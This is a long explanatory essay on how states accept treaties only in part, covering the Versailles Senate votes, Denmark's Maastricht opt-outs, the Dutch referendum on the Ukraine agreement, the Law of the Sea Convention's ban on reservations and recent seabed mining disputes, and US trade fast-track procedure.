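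By negotiating, Britain still gained an added article in the new treaty that kept the canal neutral through any change of sovereignty over the land it crossed. It would have had no occasion to ask for this article if it had simply accepted or rejected the amendments. The United States took control of the Panama Canal Zone two years after the treaty. The equal-terms clause also proved valuable after Congress exempted American ships on coastal routes from the canal's tolls in 1912. Britain protested that this broke the treaty, and Congress repealed the exemption in 1914.

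The other state can also respond to a change with one of its own. The Senate struck Article II from a treaty with France signed in 1800. The article had postponed two disputes, over American claims for ships the French had seized and over the alliance and trade treaties of 1778. Napoleon accepted the deletion on condition that both countries give up the claims covered by the article. The Senate agreed, which freed the United States from the alliance but ended American shipowners' claims against France. The shipowners spent most of the century asking Congress for compensation instead. Napoleon used the same defence as the states that answered Syria and Tunisia by excluding linked terms.

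### Versailles: three votes and no treaty

The Treaty of Versailles, which ended the First World War with Germany, had more than two dozen signatories. The International Law Commission notes that such peace treaties look multilateral but may be two-party treaties with several states on one side. The victors settled the terms of Versailles through months of bargaining with one another, and US President Woodrow Wilson took part in person. The first part of the treaty was the Covenant of the League of Nations.

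Republicans controlled the Senate by 49 seats to 47. Henry Cabot Lodge, who chaired its Foreign Relations Committee, proposed fourteen reservations. The most important concerned Article X of the Covenant, which committed members to protect one another's territory and independence against outside aggression. Under Lodge's reservation, the United States would have no such obligation unless Congress accepted it in each case. Other reservations withheld American assent to the transfer of Germany's rights in the Chinese province of Shantung to Japan, and made the United States the sole judge of whether it had met the conditions for leaving the League.

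How much the reservation to Article X would have changed is debatable. The Constitution already gave Congress the power to declare war, and Wilson had told senators that the article was "binding in conscience only, not in law". Yet he regarded that moral commitment as the heart of the League. On the eve of the vote he told Democratic senators that Lodge's resolution would nullify the treaty, and asked them to oppose it.

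| Text before the Senate | For | Against | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 1919, with Lodge's reservations | 39 | 55 | 63 |
| 19 November 1919, without reservations | 38 | 53 | 61 |
| 19 March 1920, with revised reservations | 49 | 35 | 56 |

More than seventy of the 96 senators voted for the treaty in one version or the other on 19 November. They formed two groups, and each voted as if it preferred no treaty to the other's version. Most Democrats followed Wilson and rejected the treaty with Lodge's reservations, and most Republicans rejected it without them. About thirteen Republicans, known as the irreconcilables, opposed it in any form. Either of the two larger groups could have carried the treaty by accepting the other's version. For example, the 42 Democrats who voted against Lodge's version would have raised its total from 39 to 81. Each group apparently hoped the other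 would give way first.

The voting rules made this worse, because a reservation needed only a simple majority while the treaty needed two thirds. The irreconcilables, who did not want a treaty at all, could therefore help Lodge attach terms that most Democrats would not accept, and then vote against the result. Someone who has to approve an AI-negotiated agreement on behalf of a divided board could face the same tactic.

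In March, 21 Democrats defied Wilson and voted for the treaty with reservations, which gave it a clear majority but left it seven votes short of the two-thirds it needed. If seven of the 23 Democrats who stayed loyal had switched, it would have passed. For this reason, the historian Thomas Bailey put much of the blame on Wilson in *Woodrow Wilson and the Great Betrayal* (1945). But Wilson might have refused to ratify the treaty even if the Senate had approved it, since the final decision was his.

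The Allies never had to respond to the Senate's reservations. Lodge's November text required written acceptance from three of the four main Allied powers, while the March text would have treated their silence as consent. Lord Grey, a former British foreign secretary who had just returned from a mission to Washington, wrote to *The Times* in January 1920 that Britain should accept American membership of the League with reservations. The other governments would probably have preferred this to American absence, though Japan had reason to resent the reservation on Shantung.

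France suffered the clearest loss. During the negotiations it had dropped its demand to detach the Rhineland from Germany, in exchange for separate treaties in which the United States and Britain promised to defend it against a German attack. The Senate never voted on the American treaty. The British promise depended on the American one, so it lapsed too. The main treaty, which contained France's concession, came into force without the United States in January 1920, but the treaties that promised France something in return never did. Someone comparing the terms of only one text would miss such a trade.

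The United States then got something close to the selective ratification that the Senate had failed to agree on. In the Treaty of Berlin of August 1921, Germany granted it the rights and advantages that Versailles gave the victors, while the United States declared itself not bound by the League's Covenant. Germany had little power to refuse, and the Allies, whose concessions had helped produce the Versailles terms, were not parties to the new treaty.

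### Denmark votes twice

The senators could write down what they objected to, but voters in a referendum normally can only accept or reject a treaty as a whole. When they reject it, their government has to work out which part they would want changed.

The Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union, needed ratification by all twelve members of the European Community. On 2 June 1992 Danish voters rejected it by 50.7 per cent to 49.3, a margin of about 47,000 votes. Denmark could legally block the treaty for everyone, but its partners could threaten to try to build the Union without Denmark. Two days after the vote, their foreign ministers ruled out reopening the text.

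In October, seven of the eight parties in the Danish parliament, including one that had campaigned for a no vote, agreed on four subjects from which Denmark should be exempt. The heads of government accepted these exemptions at a summit in Edinburgh in December. They did this through a separate decision that applied only to Denmark and that they declared compatible with the treaty, so no other country had to ratify anything new. These opt-outs differ from reservations because the other countries negotiated and agreed to them.

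| Subject | What changed in 1992 | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Union citizenship | Nothing of substance: the decision confirmed that it did not replace national citizenship | The Amsterdam Treaty wrote the same principle into EU law for every member in 1999 |
| Single currency | Little: a protocol to the treaty already let Denmark stay out, and Denmark now said that it would | 53.2 per cent of voters rejected the euro in 2000 |
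| Defence | Denmark would take no part in decisions with defence implications | 66.9 per cent voted to give up the opt-out in June 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine |
| Justice and home affairs | Little at first, because governments still cooperated on these subjects by unanimity | The opt-out grew in importance as the EU gained powers; 53.1 per cent voted in 2015 against loosening it |

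Denmark has given up its defence opt-out, and its citizenship opt-out no longer serves a purpose. Its opt-outs on the euro and justice remain.

On 18 May 1993 the Danes approved the same treaty, now with the Edinburgh decision, by 56.7 per cent to 43.3. The swing of about seven points is consistent with the opt-outs having met voters' objections, but other things had changed too. The Socialist People's Party had moved from no to yes, a new government had taken office, and voters had reason to think that a second refusal would leave Denmark outside. On the night of the result, riots broke out in Copenhagen and police shot and wounded at least eleven people, so some opponents plainly felt that their objections had not been met.

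The later votes are better evidence that the opt-outs matched something Danish voters wanted. They refused to give up the currency and justice opt-outs when their government asked them to, and gave up the defence opt-out once they had changed their minds. The Edinburgh decision made these votes possible by letting Denmark drop any opt-out later without asking the other member states to renegotiate.

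The other member states gave up little. Denmark promised not to prevent them from cooperating more closely on defence, and agreed to hand over the Union's rotating chair whenever defence questions came up. The Maastricht Treaty entered into force ten months late, in November 1993, though a case before the German constitutional court also held it up. Denmark has borne most of the disadvantages of staying out. When the EU put its police agency, Europol, under new rules in 2017, the justice opt-out forced Denmark to leave as a full member and negotiate a cooperation agreement with weaker rights.

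Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) calls the set of agreements that a country's ratifiers would approve its "win-set". A negotiator whose ratifiers are hard to please can use them to extract concessions, but a small win-set also makes it more likely that there will be no agreement. Before June 1992, Denmark's partners had no particular reason to believe that its win-set excluded the treaty. The referendum showed that it did, and within six months they agreed to exemptions. They gave up little by doing so, because Denmark was refusing to join certain projects. If it had demanded a share of someone else's gains, such as more money from the Union's budget, another country would have had to pay.

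### The Dutch vote on Ukraine

The EU's association agreement with Ukraine combined a large free-trade deal with political cooperation. It needed ratification by Ukraine, the EU and each of the EU's 28 member states. The Dutch parliament approved it in 2015, but a new law let citizens demand an advisory referendum on an act of parliament by collecting 300,000 signatures. On 6 April 2016, 61 per cent of those voting opposed the agreement. Turnout was 32 per cent, just above the 30 per cent required for a valid result.

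The result did not bind parliament, but the law obliged the government to propose either repealing the approval or going ahead regardless. Prime Minister Mark Rutte looked for a third option and asked the other heads of government for a statement of what the agreement meant. Amending the agreement would have required the consent of Ukraine and 27 other states, all of which had already ratified. An exemption for the Netherlands alone would also have been awkward, because the EU itself was a party and much of the agreement, including most of the trade part, fell within the EU's powers.

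They adopted it on 15 December 2016 as a decision binding on the 28 member states. It can be tested point by point against the agreement:

- **Membership.** The decision confirms that the agreement does not make Ukraine a candidate for EU membership or commit the EU to doing so later. The agreement acknowledged Ukraine's European aspirations but promised no membership.
- **Defence.** The decision confirms that there is no duty to give Ukraine security guarantees or military aid. The agreement provided for dialogue and cooperation on security, without any promise of defence.
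- **Migration.** The decision confirms that Ukrainians gain no right to live and work freely in the EU. The agreement left access to jobs largely to each country's own laws.
- **Money.** The decision confirms that member states need not give Ukraine additional financial support. The agreement made Ukraine eligible for EU assistance but set no sums for individual states to pay.
- **Corruption.** The decision describes the fight against corruption as central to the relationship. Article 3 of the agreement already did so.

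No obligation changed on any of these points. The heads of government also recorded that their decision fully conformed with the agreement, so nobody had to ratify the agreement again. The decision's only legal effect was that the 28 could no longer argue with one another that the agreement required, say, military aid. Under guideline 1.6.3 of the Guide to Practice, reprinted by the Centre for International Law, one side's interpretation of a two-party treaty becomes the authentic one if the other side accepts it. Ukraine was not a party to the decision, so it kept whatever rights the text gave it.

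The Dutch lower house approved the agreement again in February 2017 by 89 votes to 55, and the Senate followed in May. The agreement entered into full force on 1 September.

A clarification can answer an objection based on a misreading. Some Dutch voters believed that the agreement would lead directly to Ukrainian membership or oblige their country to defend Ukraine, and the decision gave them a binding assurance that it did neither. For voters who thought Ukraine too corrupt to be a partner, the decision only repeated a sentence already in the agreement. Others were voting about something other than the agreement. A member of one of the citizens' groups behind the referendum told a Dutch newspaper that the group did not care about Ukraine and wanted to strain relations between the Netherlands and the EU. No change to the agreement could have satisfied voters with that aim, and the low turnout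 makes it hard to know how many voters of each kind there were.

The assurance on membership covered only what the agreement itself required, so it did not prevent the EU from later making Ukraine a candidate for membership. The EU's heads of government did so unanimously in June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion. Rutte, who had obtained the assurance, was one of them. Dutch voters could not demand another referendum, because parliament had repealed the referendum law in 2018.

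## The Law of the Sea Convention: a package that bans reservations

Denmark's partners could exempt it from parts of the Maastricht Treaty because it was only declining to join certain projects. Exempting a coastal state from the rules on foreign shipping would have harmed other countries far more. From 1973 to 1982, the negotiators of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea traded concessions on subjects as different as fishing, submarine routes and mining. They banned reservations so that no state could keep what it had gained while dropping what it had conceded in return.

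### What the states traded

Maritime states had long treated the sea as open to everyone, except for a belt along each coast, often three nautical miles wide. After 1945 coastal states claimed more of it, some for fish and others for oil under the seabed, and a few Latin American states claimed 200 miles. The United States and the Soviet Union feared that these claims would restrict the routes their navies used.

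The Strait of Hormuz, for example, is about 21 nautical miles wide at its narrowest point. If the states on both sides claim three miles of territorial sea, a 15-mile strip remains in the middle where any warship may sail, but if both claim twelve, their waters cover the whole width. Foreign ships may still cross another state's territorial sea, but under the ordinary rules submarines have to surface and aircraft have no right to fly over. The conference let coastal states claim twelve miles and, in exchange, created a right of "transit passage" through such straits for ships and aircraft, which the states along the strait may not suspend. If a coastal state could strike out transit passage, it would keep the wider territorial sea without giving the naval powers the right they received in exchange.

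Reciprocity would not have deterred Oman from refusing transit passage to other states. They could have refused it to Oman in their own straits, but most states don't have a strait.

| Subject | Main gain | What others got in return |
|---|---|---|
| Territorial sea | Coastal states control the sea out to 12 miles | Transit passage through straits |
| Exclusive economic zone | Coastal states own the fish, oil and other resources out to 200 miles | Freedom to sail, fly and lay cables there, and some access to surplus fish for landlocked neighbours |
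| Continental shelf beyond 200 miles | States with broad shelves keep the resources of the seabed further out | A share of the revenue |
| Deep seabed | Developing states get an international authority that controls mining and shares the proceeds | Access to mine sites for the industrial states' companies |
| Disputes | States can take one another to a court or tribunal | Coastal states need not defend most decisions about their fish stocks there |

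The bargain over the continental shelf is the easiest to document. Tommy Koh of Singapore, the conference's last president, said that states with broad shelves got the wider definition in Article 76 in return for agreeing to share revenue. Under Article 82, a state pays nothing for the first five years of production at a site beyond 200 miles. It then pays 1 per cent of the value or volume of production, and the rate rises by one point a year to 7 per cent.

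Other trades linked provisions in different rows of the table. Many delegates understood that developing countries would accept transit passage if the naval powers accepted the seabed regime, which mattered far more to the developing countries. The Convention's text does not connect the two.

### Why the conference worked by consensus

The United Nations had already held two conferences on the law of the sea. The first, in 1958, split the subject into four conventions and a separate optional protocol on disputes, and let each state choose which to join. That conference did not settle the width of the territorial sea. The second tried to do so in 1960, but a compromise failed by one vote.

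The third conference started from the view that the ocean's problems were connected and that states had to consider them together. According to an account published by the United Nations (2014), the delegates adopted a "Gentleman's Agreement" not to vote on matters of substance until they had exhausted all efforts at consensus. They could declare those efforts exhausted only with the support of two thirds of the representatives voting, including a majority of the states taking part in that session.

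Koh gave the reason in his closing remarks, reprinted in the International Seabed Authority's *Compendium of Basic Documents* (2001). He said that states that voted against a proposal would naturally not feel bound by it, while consensus forced majorities and minorities to accommodate one another. In 1951, the International Court of Justice had cited majority voting as an argument for allowing reservations to the Genocide Convention. Consensus removes that argument, because a state that cannot be outvoted has less need to make reservations later.

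About 160 delegations could not bargain in one room, so the conference divided 25 subjects among separate groups on the condition that the results would be combined into one package. In 1975 the chairmen of the three main committees each wrote a single draft, choosing freely among the proposals or writing their own wording. From 1977 a delegation that wanted to change the combined text had to show "widespread and substantial support". This rule gave six officers of the conference unusual power, since their wording stood unless enough states united against it. It also kept the package together while the last disputes continued, because no state could remove a term by withholding its agreement.

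The conference finally failed to reach consensus over the seabed, and in April 1982 the United States asked for a vote. The Convention was adopted by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela voted against it. Turkey, which had an unresolved dispute with Greece over the Aegean, had proposed deleting the ban on reservations, but the other delegations had rejected this by a large majority.

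### The ban and its exceptions

Article 309 of the Convention, reproduced in the United Nations' *Final Provisions*, bans reservations and exceptions "unless expressly permitted by other articles". Without this ban, the object-and-purpose test would have applied, and states would have had to argue about whether, say, the rules on straits were part of the Convention's core.

Koh connected the ban to the bargaining at the end of the conference. He said the Convention was a series of compromises that formed a whole, so states could not "pick what they like and disregard what they do not like" or claim rights under it without taking on the matching duties. Robert Jennings, a British jurist and later president of the International Court of Justice, also thought package deals and reservations were incompatible.

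Article 298 is the main exception, and it deals only with courts. A state may declare, when it joins or at any later time, that it does not accept compulsory procedures for disputes of these kinds:

- disputes about sea boundaries with neighbouring states, and about historic bays or historic titles to waters;
- disputes about military activities, and about certain law enforcement over fishing and marine research;
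- disputes that the United Nations Security Council is dealing with.

The list is closed, so a state cannot add pollution or the freedom of navigation to avoid lawsuits over them. The dissenting judges of 1951 had recommended this kind of list.

A state that uses an exception to exclude a category of disputes also cannot sue other states over such disputes unless they consent. If it excludes boundary disputes, it may still have to take part in conciliation, in which a panel hears both sides and recommends a settlement but cannot impose one. Australia excluded boundary disputes in March 2002, two months before Timor-Leste became independent. Timor-Leste used the conciliation procedure in 2016, and the two countries signed a boundary treaty in 2018.

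China excluded every permitted category of dispute in 2006. The Philippines still brought a case in 2013 over China's claims in the South China Sea, and framed it to avoid the exclusions. In 2016 the arbitrators ruled on whether certain rocks could generate economic zones and on China's claim to historic rights over resources, because they regarded neither as a dispute about boundaries or historic title. They declined to rule on a standoff between Chinese and Philippine vessels at Second Thomas Shoal, which they considered a military activity. China rejected the award. It had a plausible complaint that the two issues were hard to separate, since an island's status affects where a boundary runs. But if the arbitrators had read the exclusions broadly, any state could have used a permitted exception as a general way to avoid the courts.

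### Declarations that come close to reservations

Article 310 allows a state to make declarations when it joins, for example to explain how it will bring its own laws into line with the Convention. It may not use them to "exclude or to modify the legal effect" of the Convention's terms. A declaration is judged by its content, whatever the state calls it, as the Swiss declaration was in *Belilos*.

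L. D. M. Nelson, a judge of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, examined the practice in *Declarations, Statements and "Disguised Reservations" with Respect to the Convention on the Law of the Sea* (2001). He found that some declarations are in effect reservations, which Article 309 forbids. The one the Philippines made on signing is a clear example. The Convention gives island states such as the Philippines special rights over the waters between their islands, in exchange for letting foreign ships and aircraft pass along sea lanes. The Philippines declared that these waters were similar to internal waters under its constitution, where foreigners have no general right of passage, and that foreign ships therefore had no right of transit passage through the connecting straits.

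Australia and the Soviet Union, among others, objected. The Philippines replied to Australia in 1988 that it would abide by the Convention and harmonise its laws with it, but it did not pass a law on sea lanes until 2024. The ban therefore settled the dispute over the Philippines' obligations much sooner than it affected Philippine law.

China's declaration is harder to classify. It asserts a coastal state's right to require foreign warships to give notice or get approval before entering its territorial sea. Several Western governments deny that the Convention allows this. The text does not mention notice, so China can say that it is interpreting a point the Convention leaves open, while its critics say that it is adding a condition the naval powers would never have accepted. A state that is refused an explicit reservation can sometimes get part of what it wants by interpreting an ambiguous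 clause in its own favour.

### Rewriting Part XI for everyone

Part XI of the Convention governs the "Area", the seabed beyond any state's jurisdiction. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador, proposed that the United Nations examine how to use the Area for the benefit of mankind, and in 1970 the General Assembly declared it the "common heritage of mankind". Companies were interested in the nodules on the Pacific floor, potato-sized lumps that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese.

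Under Part XI, a company needs a contract from the International Seabed Authority, which the Convention set up in Jamaica. An applicant for a mine site had to offer an area big enough for two operations, and the Authority would keep half for developing countries or for the Enterprise, its own mining company. President Reagan's government objected to several other terms, especially the duty to share technology and the possibility that other states would later change the system without American consent.

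The industrial states could not use a reservation to drop these terms, so most of them stayed out. The sixtieth ratification, which would bring the Convention into force a year later, came on 16 November 1993. Nearly all sixty states were developing countries, and the main wealthy Western exception was Iceland. The states that had insisted on the Authority were about to get one with few rich members to pay for it and without the home governments of any of the major mining companies.

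The United Nations Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, had started informal talks in July 1990. He observed that commercial mining was no longer expected before the next century and that governments had come to favour markets over state enterprises. The terms the industrial states disliked were therefore worth less to the states that had demanded them. Negotiators met fifteen times over four years. In August 1993 a group from developed and developing countries circulated an anonymous draft, known as the "boat paper" because its cover showed a mining ship. It became the basis of the final text.

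Satya Nandan of Fiji, introducing the result in the General Assembly, said that the talks had rested on two premises. The Convention had to stay whole, with no reservations to any part, and the negotiators would deal with the industrial states' specific difficulties inside Part XI. They therefore changed the rules for all states:

| Issue | Part XI in 1982 | After the 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
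| Technology | Miners may have to sell theirs to the Enterprise | No such duty; the Enterprise buys on the open market or through joint ventures |
| Output | Limits to protect mines on land | No limits |
| The Enterprise | Member states must help to fund its first mine | No such duty, and it starts with joint ventures |
| Changes to the system | Three quarters of the parties could eventually bind the rest | This power no longer applies |

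The Agreement also offers a seat on the Authority's governing Council to the state that had the largest economy when the Convention entered into force. That state is the United States, which has never joined and so has never taken the seat.

An exemption for the industrial states would have produced two sets of mining rules, which the participants in the talks agreed to avoid. But some states had already ratified the old text, so the negotiators considered whether those states could consent to a change by silence. Under the Agreement's simplified procedure, a state that had ratified the Convention and then signed the Agreement would be bound after a year unless it gave notice that it did not want to use the procedure. Any state that joined the Convention later would accept the Agreement automatically. More than a dozen early parties never formally joined the Agreement, though in practice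 they work in the Authority under the Agreement's rules.

In effect, the states had sent Part XI back to the negotiators. The new talks took four years and succeeded partly because mining had become much less urgent. The developing countries gave up terms they had bargained for, while the naval powers kept transit passage unchanged. In return, more states joined the Convention, including Germany in 1994, Japan in 1996 and Britain in 1997. By November 2014 it had 166 parties, including the European Union. Whether the exchange was fair to the developing countries depends on what they would have received under the original Part XI, which was probably little while no one was mining.

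### The benefits without the treaty

President Clinton sent the Convention and the Agreement to the Senate in 1994. The Senate's Foreign Relations Committee approved them in 2004 and 2007, but the full Senate has never voted on them. The United States has relied on most of the Convention's other rules as customary international law, the practices that states generally follow because they regard them as legally required. A customary rule binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty, unless they persistently objected while the rule was forming.

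In March 1983, President Reagan announced that the United States would follow the Convention's rules on traditional uses of the ocean, such as navigation, and respect other states' coastal zones as long as those states respected American rights. He continued to reject the seabed regime. On the same day, he proclaimed a 200-mile economic zone for the United States.

Koh had argued against this in advance. He said that transit passage and the wider continental shelf were new concepts, not existing law that anyone could claim, and concluded that a state outside the Convention could not invoke Article 76. Iran went further when it signed in 1982, declaring that some of the terms were a "quid pro quo" and that only parties should benefit from them. It named transit passage first, as a warning to the United States about Hormuz. Iran then failed to ratify the Convention itself, which weakens its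 claim that others must join to enjoy the rights.

Since then, courts have accepted some of the traded terms as custom. The International Court of Justice recognised the economic zone as customary law in 1985, three years after the conference ended. In 2012 it held the same of the basic definition of the shelf in Article 76, in a case involving Colombia, which is not a party. Custom forms one rule at a time from what states do, and judges identifying it do not consider what a term was exchanged for. Customary law therefore in effect allows the selective ratification that Article 309 forbids, because widely followed rules can apply to non-parties while institutions that need members and money cannot.

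In December 2023 the United States used the formulas in Article 76 to announce the outer limits of its continental shelf beyond 200 miles, an area of about a million square kilometres. Because it has not joined the convention, it has no treaty duty to make the payments under Article 82. On this point it gets what broad-shelf states gained in the trade Koh described without the obligation they accepted in return. The loss to others is only potential so far, and some American offshore leases include a clause about the payments in case the country joins.

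The American position is easier to defend on navigation. The United States recognises other states' economic zones and territorial seas, so it gives coastal states much of what they got in exchange for transit passage. The disagreement is over whether the seabed regime was part of the same exchange, and those who took part in the conference are better placed to know this than anyone who reads the text. By 2016 even Koh sounded less troubled. In a newspaper article, *Peace at Sea* (Koh 2016), he noted that the United States recognised the Convention as customary law and sought to conform to it, but he did not mention the exception for mining.

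States that stay outside the Convention do give up some advantages. The United States cannot vote in the Authority, nominate members to the commission that reviews claims to the outer shelf, or bring cases under the Convention. It also has to show that each rule it relies on is customary law, while a party can cite the text.

### Mining outside the Authority

Despite these drawbacks, President Trump ordered agencies in April 2025 to speed up permits for seabed mining in American and international waters. For international waters, the agencies use a 1980 statute that Congress intended as a temporary measure until the country joined a treaty.

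Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026), a lawyers' review, describes two tracks in American seabed mining policy. First, the government plans to lease areas of the American continental shelf, including a sale off American Samoa that it proposed for November 2026. Local politicians and environmental groups oppose that sale, but the Convention gives coastal states rights over their own shelves. Second, companies can apply for American permits to recover minerals beyond any state's jurisdiction, where the Convention leaves the decision to the Authority. The first track falls under the parts of the Convention that the United States accepts, and the second under the part it rejects.

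In January 2026 the American ocean agency NOAA let companies apply for exploration and recovery permits at the same time, according to *ISA moves to challenge US, curb mining race*, a commentary in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times that calls the American policy reckless. It says more than a dozen applications were reportedly under review by July. The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), but it has still not adopted rules for commercial mining. American supporters of the order can fairly ask how long companies should wait. But in 1982 Koh said that speakers from every group at the conference thought the freedom of the high seas gave no state a basis for granting exclusive title to a mine site.

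The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, is seeking permits outside the Convention while using the Convention's court to protect its position inside it. Its American subsidiary applied for a United States permit in April 2025, while two other subsidiaries, NORI and TOML, hold exploration contracts from the Authority in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone between Hawaii and Mexico. A commission of the Authority identified NORI and TOML for possible breaches of their contracts, and they sued. On 18 July 2026 the Seabed Disputes Chamber, the part of the law of the sea tribunal that hears such cases, unanimously ordered the Authority to give them information they had requested for the inquiries, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026). EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind*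 (2026) calls these the first contentious proceedings before the Chamber. The orders did not decide whether the companies had broken their contracts.

The Authority's members met in Jamaica that same month. The Assembly, in which every member has a vote, had on its agenda a request to the Chamber for an advisory opinion on what mining by non-parties would mean for the Authority. The Council had obtained an advisory opinion in 2011, on the duties of states that sponsor miners. The July meetings do not appear to have produced a request. Greenpeace, quoted in Ekolist.cz's Czech news report *Greenpeace*, complained that the Authority had failed to take a clear position, and an article published in October still listed an advisory request among the steps open to the Council. This evidence is not conclusive, because Greenpeace was campaigning and the article may have been written earlier.

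At the meetings, the Council also delayed the mining rules again and extended NORI's disputed exploration contract, as Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* reports. By Greenpeace's count, 46 states now support a moratorium on deep-sea mining.

Parties to the Convention may also be tempted to cooperate with the United States. Article 311 lets two or more parties modify some terms between themselves, but bars parties from joining any agreement that departs from the common heritage principle. Japan, a party, has a non-binding agreement with the United States on deep-sea mining, which Evans and Brett (2026) argue in *Deep Sea Mining and the Logic of Contracting Around the Commons* exposes the Authority's weakness. Because the text is non-binding, Japan can deny that it has joined a forbidden agreement. A state that cannot make a reservation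 may be able to loosen a term this way without formally rejecting it.

### Are the pollution duties part of the bargain?

Mining machines stir up sediment, and ships discharge more of it after separating the nodules. The Convention's duties on pollution are mainly in Part XII, and Mathlouthi (2026) asks which of them bind a state that mines the Area without joining the Convention. He argues that Part XII is severable from Part XI, which decides who gets the minerals. He also argues that the duties to prevent harm, to act with due diligence and to assess environmental effects beforehand bind the United States as customary law. His evidence includes US practice and US obligations under the 1958 convention on the high seas.

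Mathlouthi does not claim that all of Part XII binds states outside the Convention. Article 209(2) requires states to regulate pollution from ships and installations they control in the Area, with rules at least as effective as the international ones. He accepts that this clause does not bind non-parties, but he treats it as evidence of what customary due diligence requires.

Mathlouthi's argument seems to contradict Koh's statement that the parts form a whole, but both can be right if the duty to avoid polluting was never a concession made in exchange for something else. Koh was denying that a state could take rights without the matching duties, while Mathlouthi argues that a state keeps certain duties even if it refuses the regime. Both arguments are directed at the same conduct.

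The talks of 1990 to 1994 offer some support for that. The environment was one of the nine difficult issues on the first list, but the participants later removed it because they no longer considered it controversial. States were still fighting over technology and voting, so they seem not to have been bargaining over pollution by then. That is less true of other parts of Part XII. Maritime states accepted the powers of coastal states over polluting foreign ships, for example, only with careful limits. The Seabed Disputes Chamber also said in its 2011 opinion that the duty to carry out environmental assessments is part of customary law.

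The argument creates a problem for those who want to keep the package together. If a lawyer may take Part XII out of the Convention and apply it alone, an American lawyer may do the same with transit passage. Mathlouthi's opponents would have to accept his method to do so, and each rule would then depend on whether states generally follow it. The pollution duties and most of the navigation rules would probably meet that standard. The Authority's control over mining would be the hardest to establish against a state that has rejected it since 1982.

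Mathlouthi points out that a sediment plume from a site with an American permit could drift over an area where another company holds a contract from the Authority, and he argues that the licensing state would be responsible for the damage. The state sponsoring the other company would have a claim under customary law, but it might have no court to bring it to, because the United States is not subject to the Convention's tribunals and has not accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice since 1986.

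## Trade rounds: from optional codes to all-or-nothing packages

Trade negotiators have changed their rule about partial acceptance several times since the 1960s, while the law of the sea conference kept to one. Many of the same governments took part each time, so the trade talks are probably the closest thing in diplomacy to an experiment with such rules.

These talks took place under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty that limits tariffs, the taxes countries charge on imports, until 1994, and in the World Trade Organization (WTO) since 1995. Governments usually bargain in "rounds", which last for years and cover many subjects. The numbers of participants in the table come from Wolfe (2008), *Arguing and bargaining in the WTO*.

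| Round | Participants | Rule on accepting the results | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, 1964–67 | 62 | No common rule | Tariffs fell, but the US Congress declined two other parts |
| Tokyo, 1973–79 | 102 | Each government chose which codes to sign | Many poorer countries signed none |
| Uruguay, 1986–94 | 123 | WTO members had to accept nearly everything | Every GATT member joined |
| Doha, from 2001 | 151 by 2008 | The same | No overall agreement |

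Comparing the rounds is only a rough test of the rule. It can't explain every difference between them, because the number of participants also more than doubled and the subjects spread from tariffs to patents and banking.

### Congress gives up its amendments

Before the Kennedy Round, Congress had authorised the president to cut most tariffs by up to half, so he could make those cuts himself. His negotiators also agreed to two things outside that authority. One was a code on anti-dumping duties, the extra tariffs that countries charge on imports sold unusually cheaply. The other was an end to the "American selling price", a rule under which customs officers taxed certain imported chemicals on the usually higher price of a competing American product.

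Congress declined both. In 1968 it told the officials who applied the American dumping law to follow that law wherever it conflicted with the code. It also left the selling price rule in place for another decade. The negotiators had expected trouble over the chemicals and put them in a separate agreement. Under it, the Europeans would cut their chemical tariffs further, and some would change road taxes that fell heavily on large American cars, but only if Congress repealed the rule. When Congress did nothing, the Europeans withheld those concessions. The rest of the round could go ahead because the negotiators had made the chemicals separable, writing down exactly what depended on them.

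Other governments now had reason to doubt American promises on anything except tariffs, and the next round was to be largely about other barriers to trade. The Trade Act of 1974 responded with a procedure that became known as "fast track":

1. The president tells Congress at least 90 days before entering into an agreement, and consults the committees concerned.
2. He then submits the final text with a bill that makes the necessary changes to American law.
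3. The committees and both chambers must finish within 90 days of sitting, so nobody can bury the bill.
4. Each chamber holds an up-or-down vote after at most 20 hours of debate, and a simple majority is enough.

This removed both tools that senators had used against the Treaty of Versailles, the power to attach reservations and the two-thirds vote requirement. Congress approved the Tokyo Round results in 1979 by 395 votes to 7 in the House and 90 to 4 in the Senate.

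Congress kept its influence, however. It sets the negotiating aims in the law that grants the procedure, and its committees amend a draft of the bill in a "mock mark-up" before the president formally submits it. The president can ignore these amendments, but he needs Congress to pass the bill.

### Changing an agreement before the vote

This influence can extend to agreements that have already been signed. The United States, Mexico and Canada signed their replacement for NAFTA in November 2018. In January 2019 the Democrats took control of the US House, and their leaders would not bring the agreement to a vote without changes. The administration went back to Mexico and Canada, and on 10 December 2019 the three countries signed a protocol that amended the text.

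The protocol removed a guarantee of at least ten years' protection for the test data behind biologic medicines, which Democrats thought would keep drug prices high. It also made dispute panels harder for governments to block, created a fast procedure for complaints that individual factories were denying workers their union rights, and tightened the rule on how much North American steel carmakers must use. The House then approved the agreement by 385 votes to 41 and the Senate by 89 to 10.

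Mexico's Senate had already approved the original text in June, so it had to vote again on the protocol, which it approved within two days. Then the Mexican negotiator, Jesús Seade, found that the American bill provided for up to five labour attachés in Mexico, which the protocol did not mention. He flew to Washington and obtained a letter promising that the attachés would not act as inspectors. The ban on amendments therefore protected Mexico from changes on the floor of Congress, but not from changes that the House demanded before the vote or from additions to the American bill.

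The administration could have started the timetable for a vote by sending the bill earlier, but the procedure is only a rule of each chamber, which can change it at any time. When President Bush submitted an agreement with Colombia in April 2008 without the consent of House leaders, the House voted to suspend the timetable. Congress approved the agreement only in 2011, after Colombia had promised further steps to protect trade unionists.

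The latest law granting the procedure, passed in 2015, covered agreements signed before July 2021. Congress has not renewed it, so an agreement signed since then has no guaranteed vote and no protection against amendments. Presidents have mostly relied instead on deals that they can carry out under their existing powers, without Congress's approval.

### The Tokyo codes

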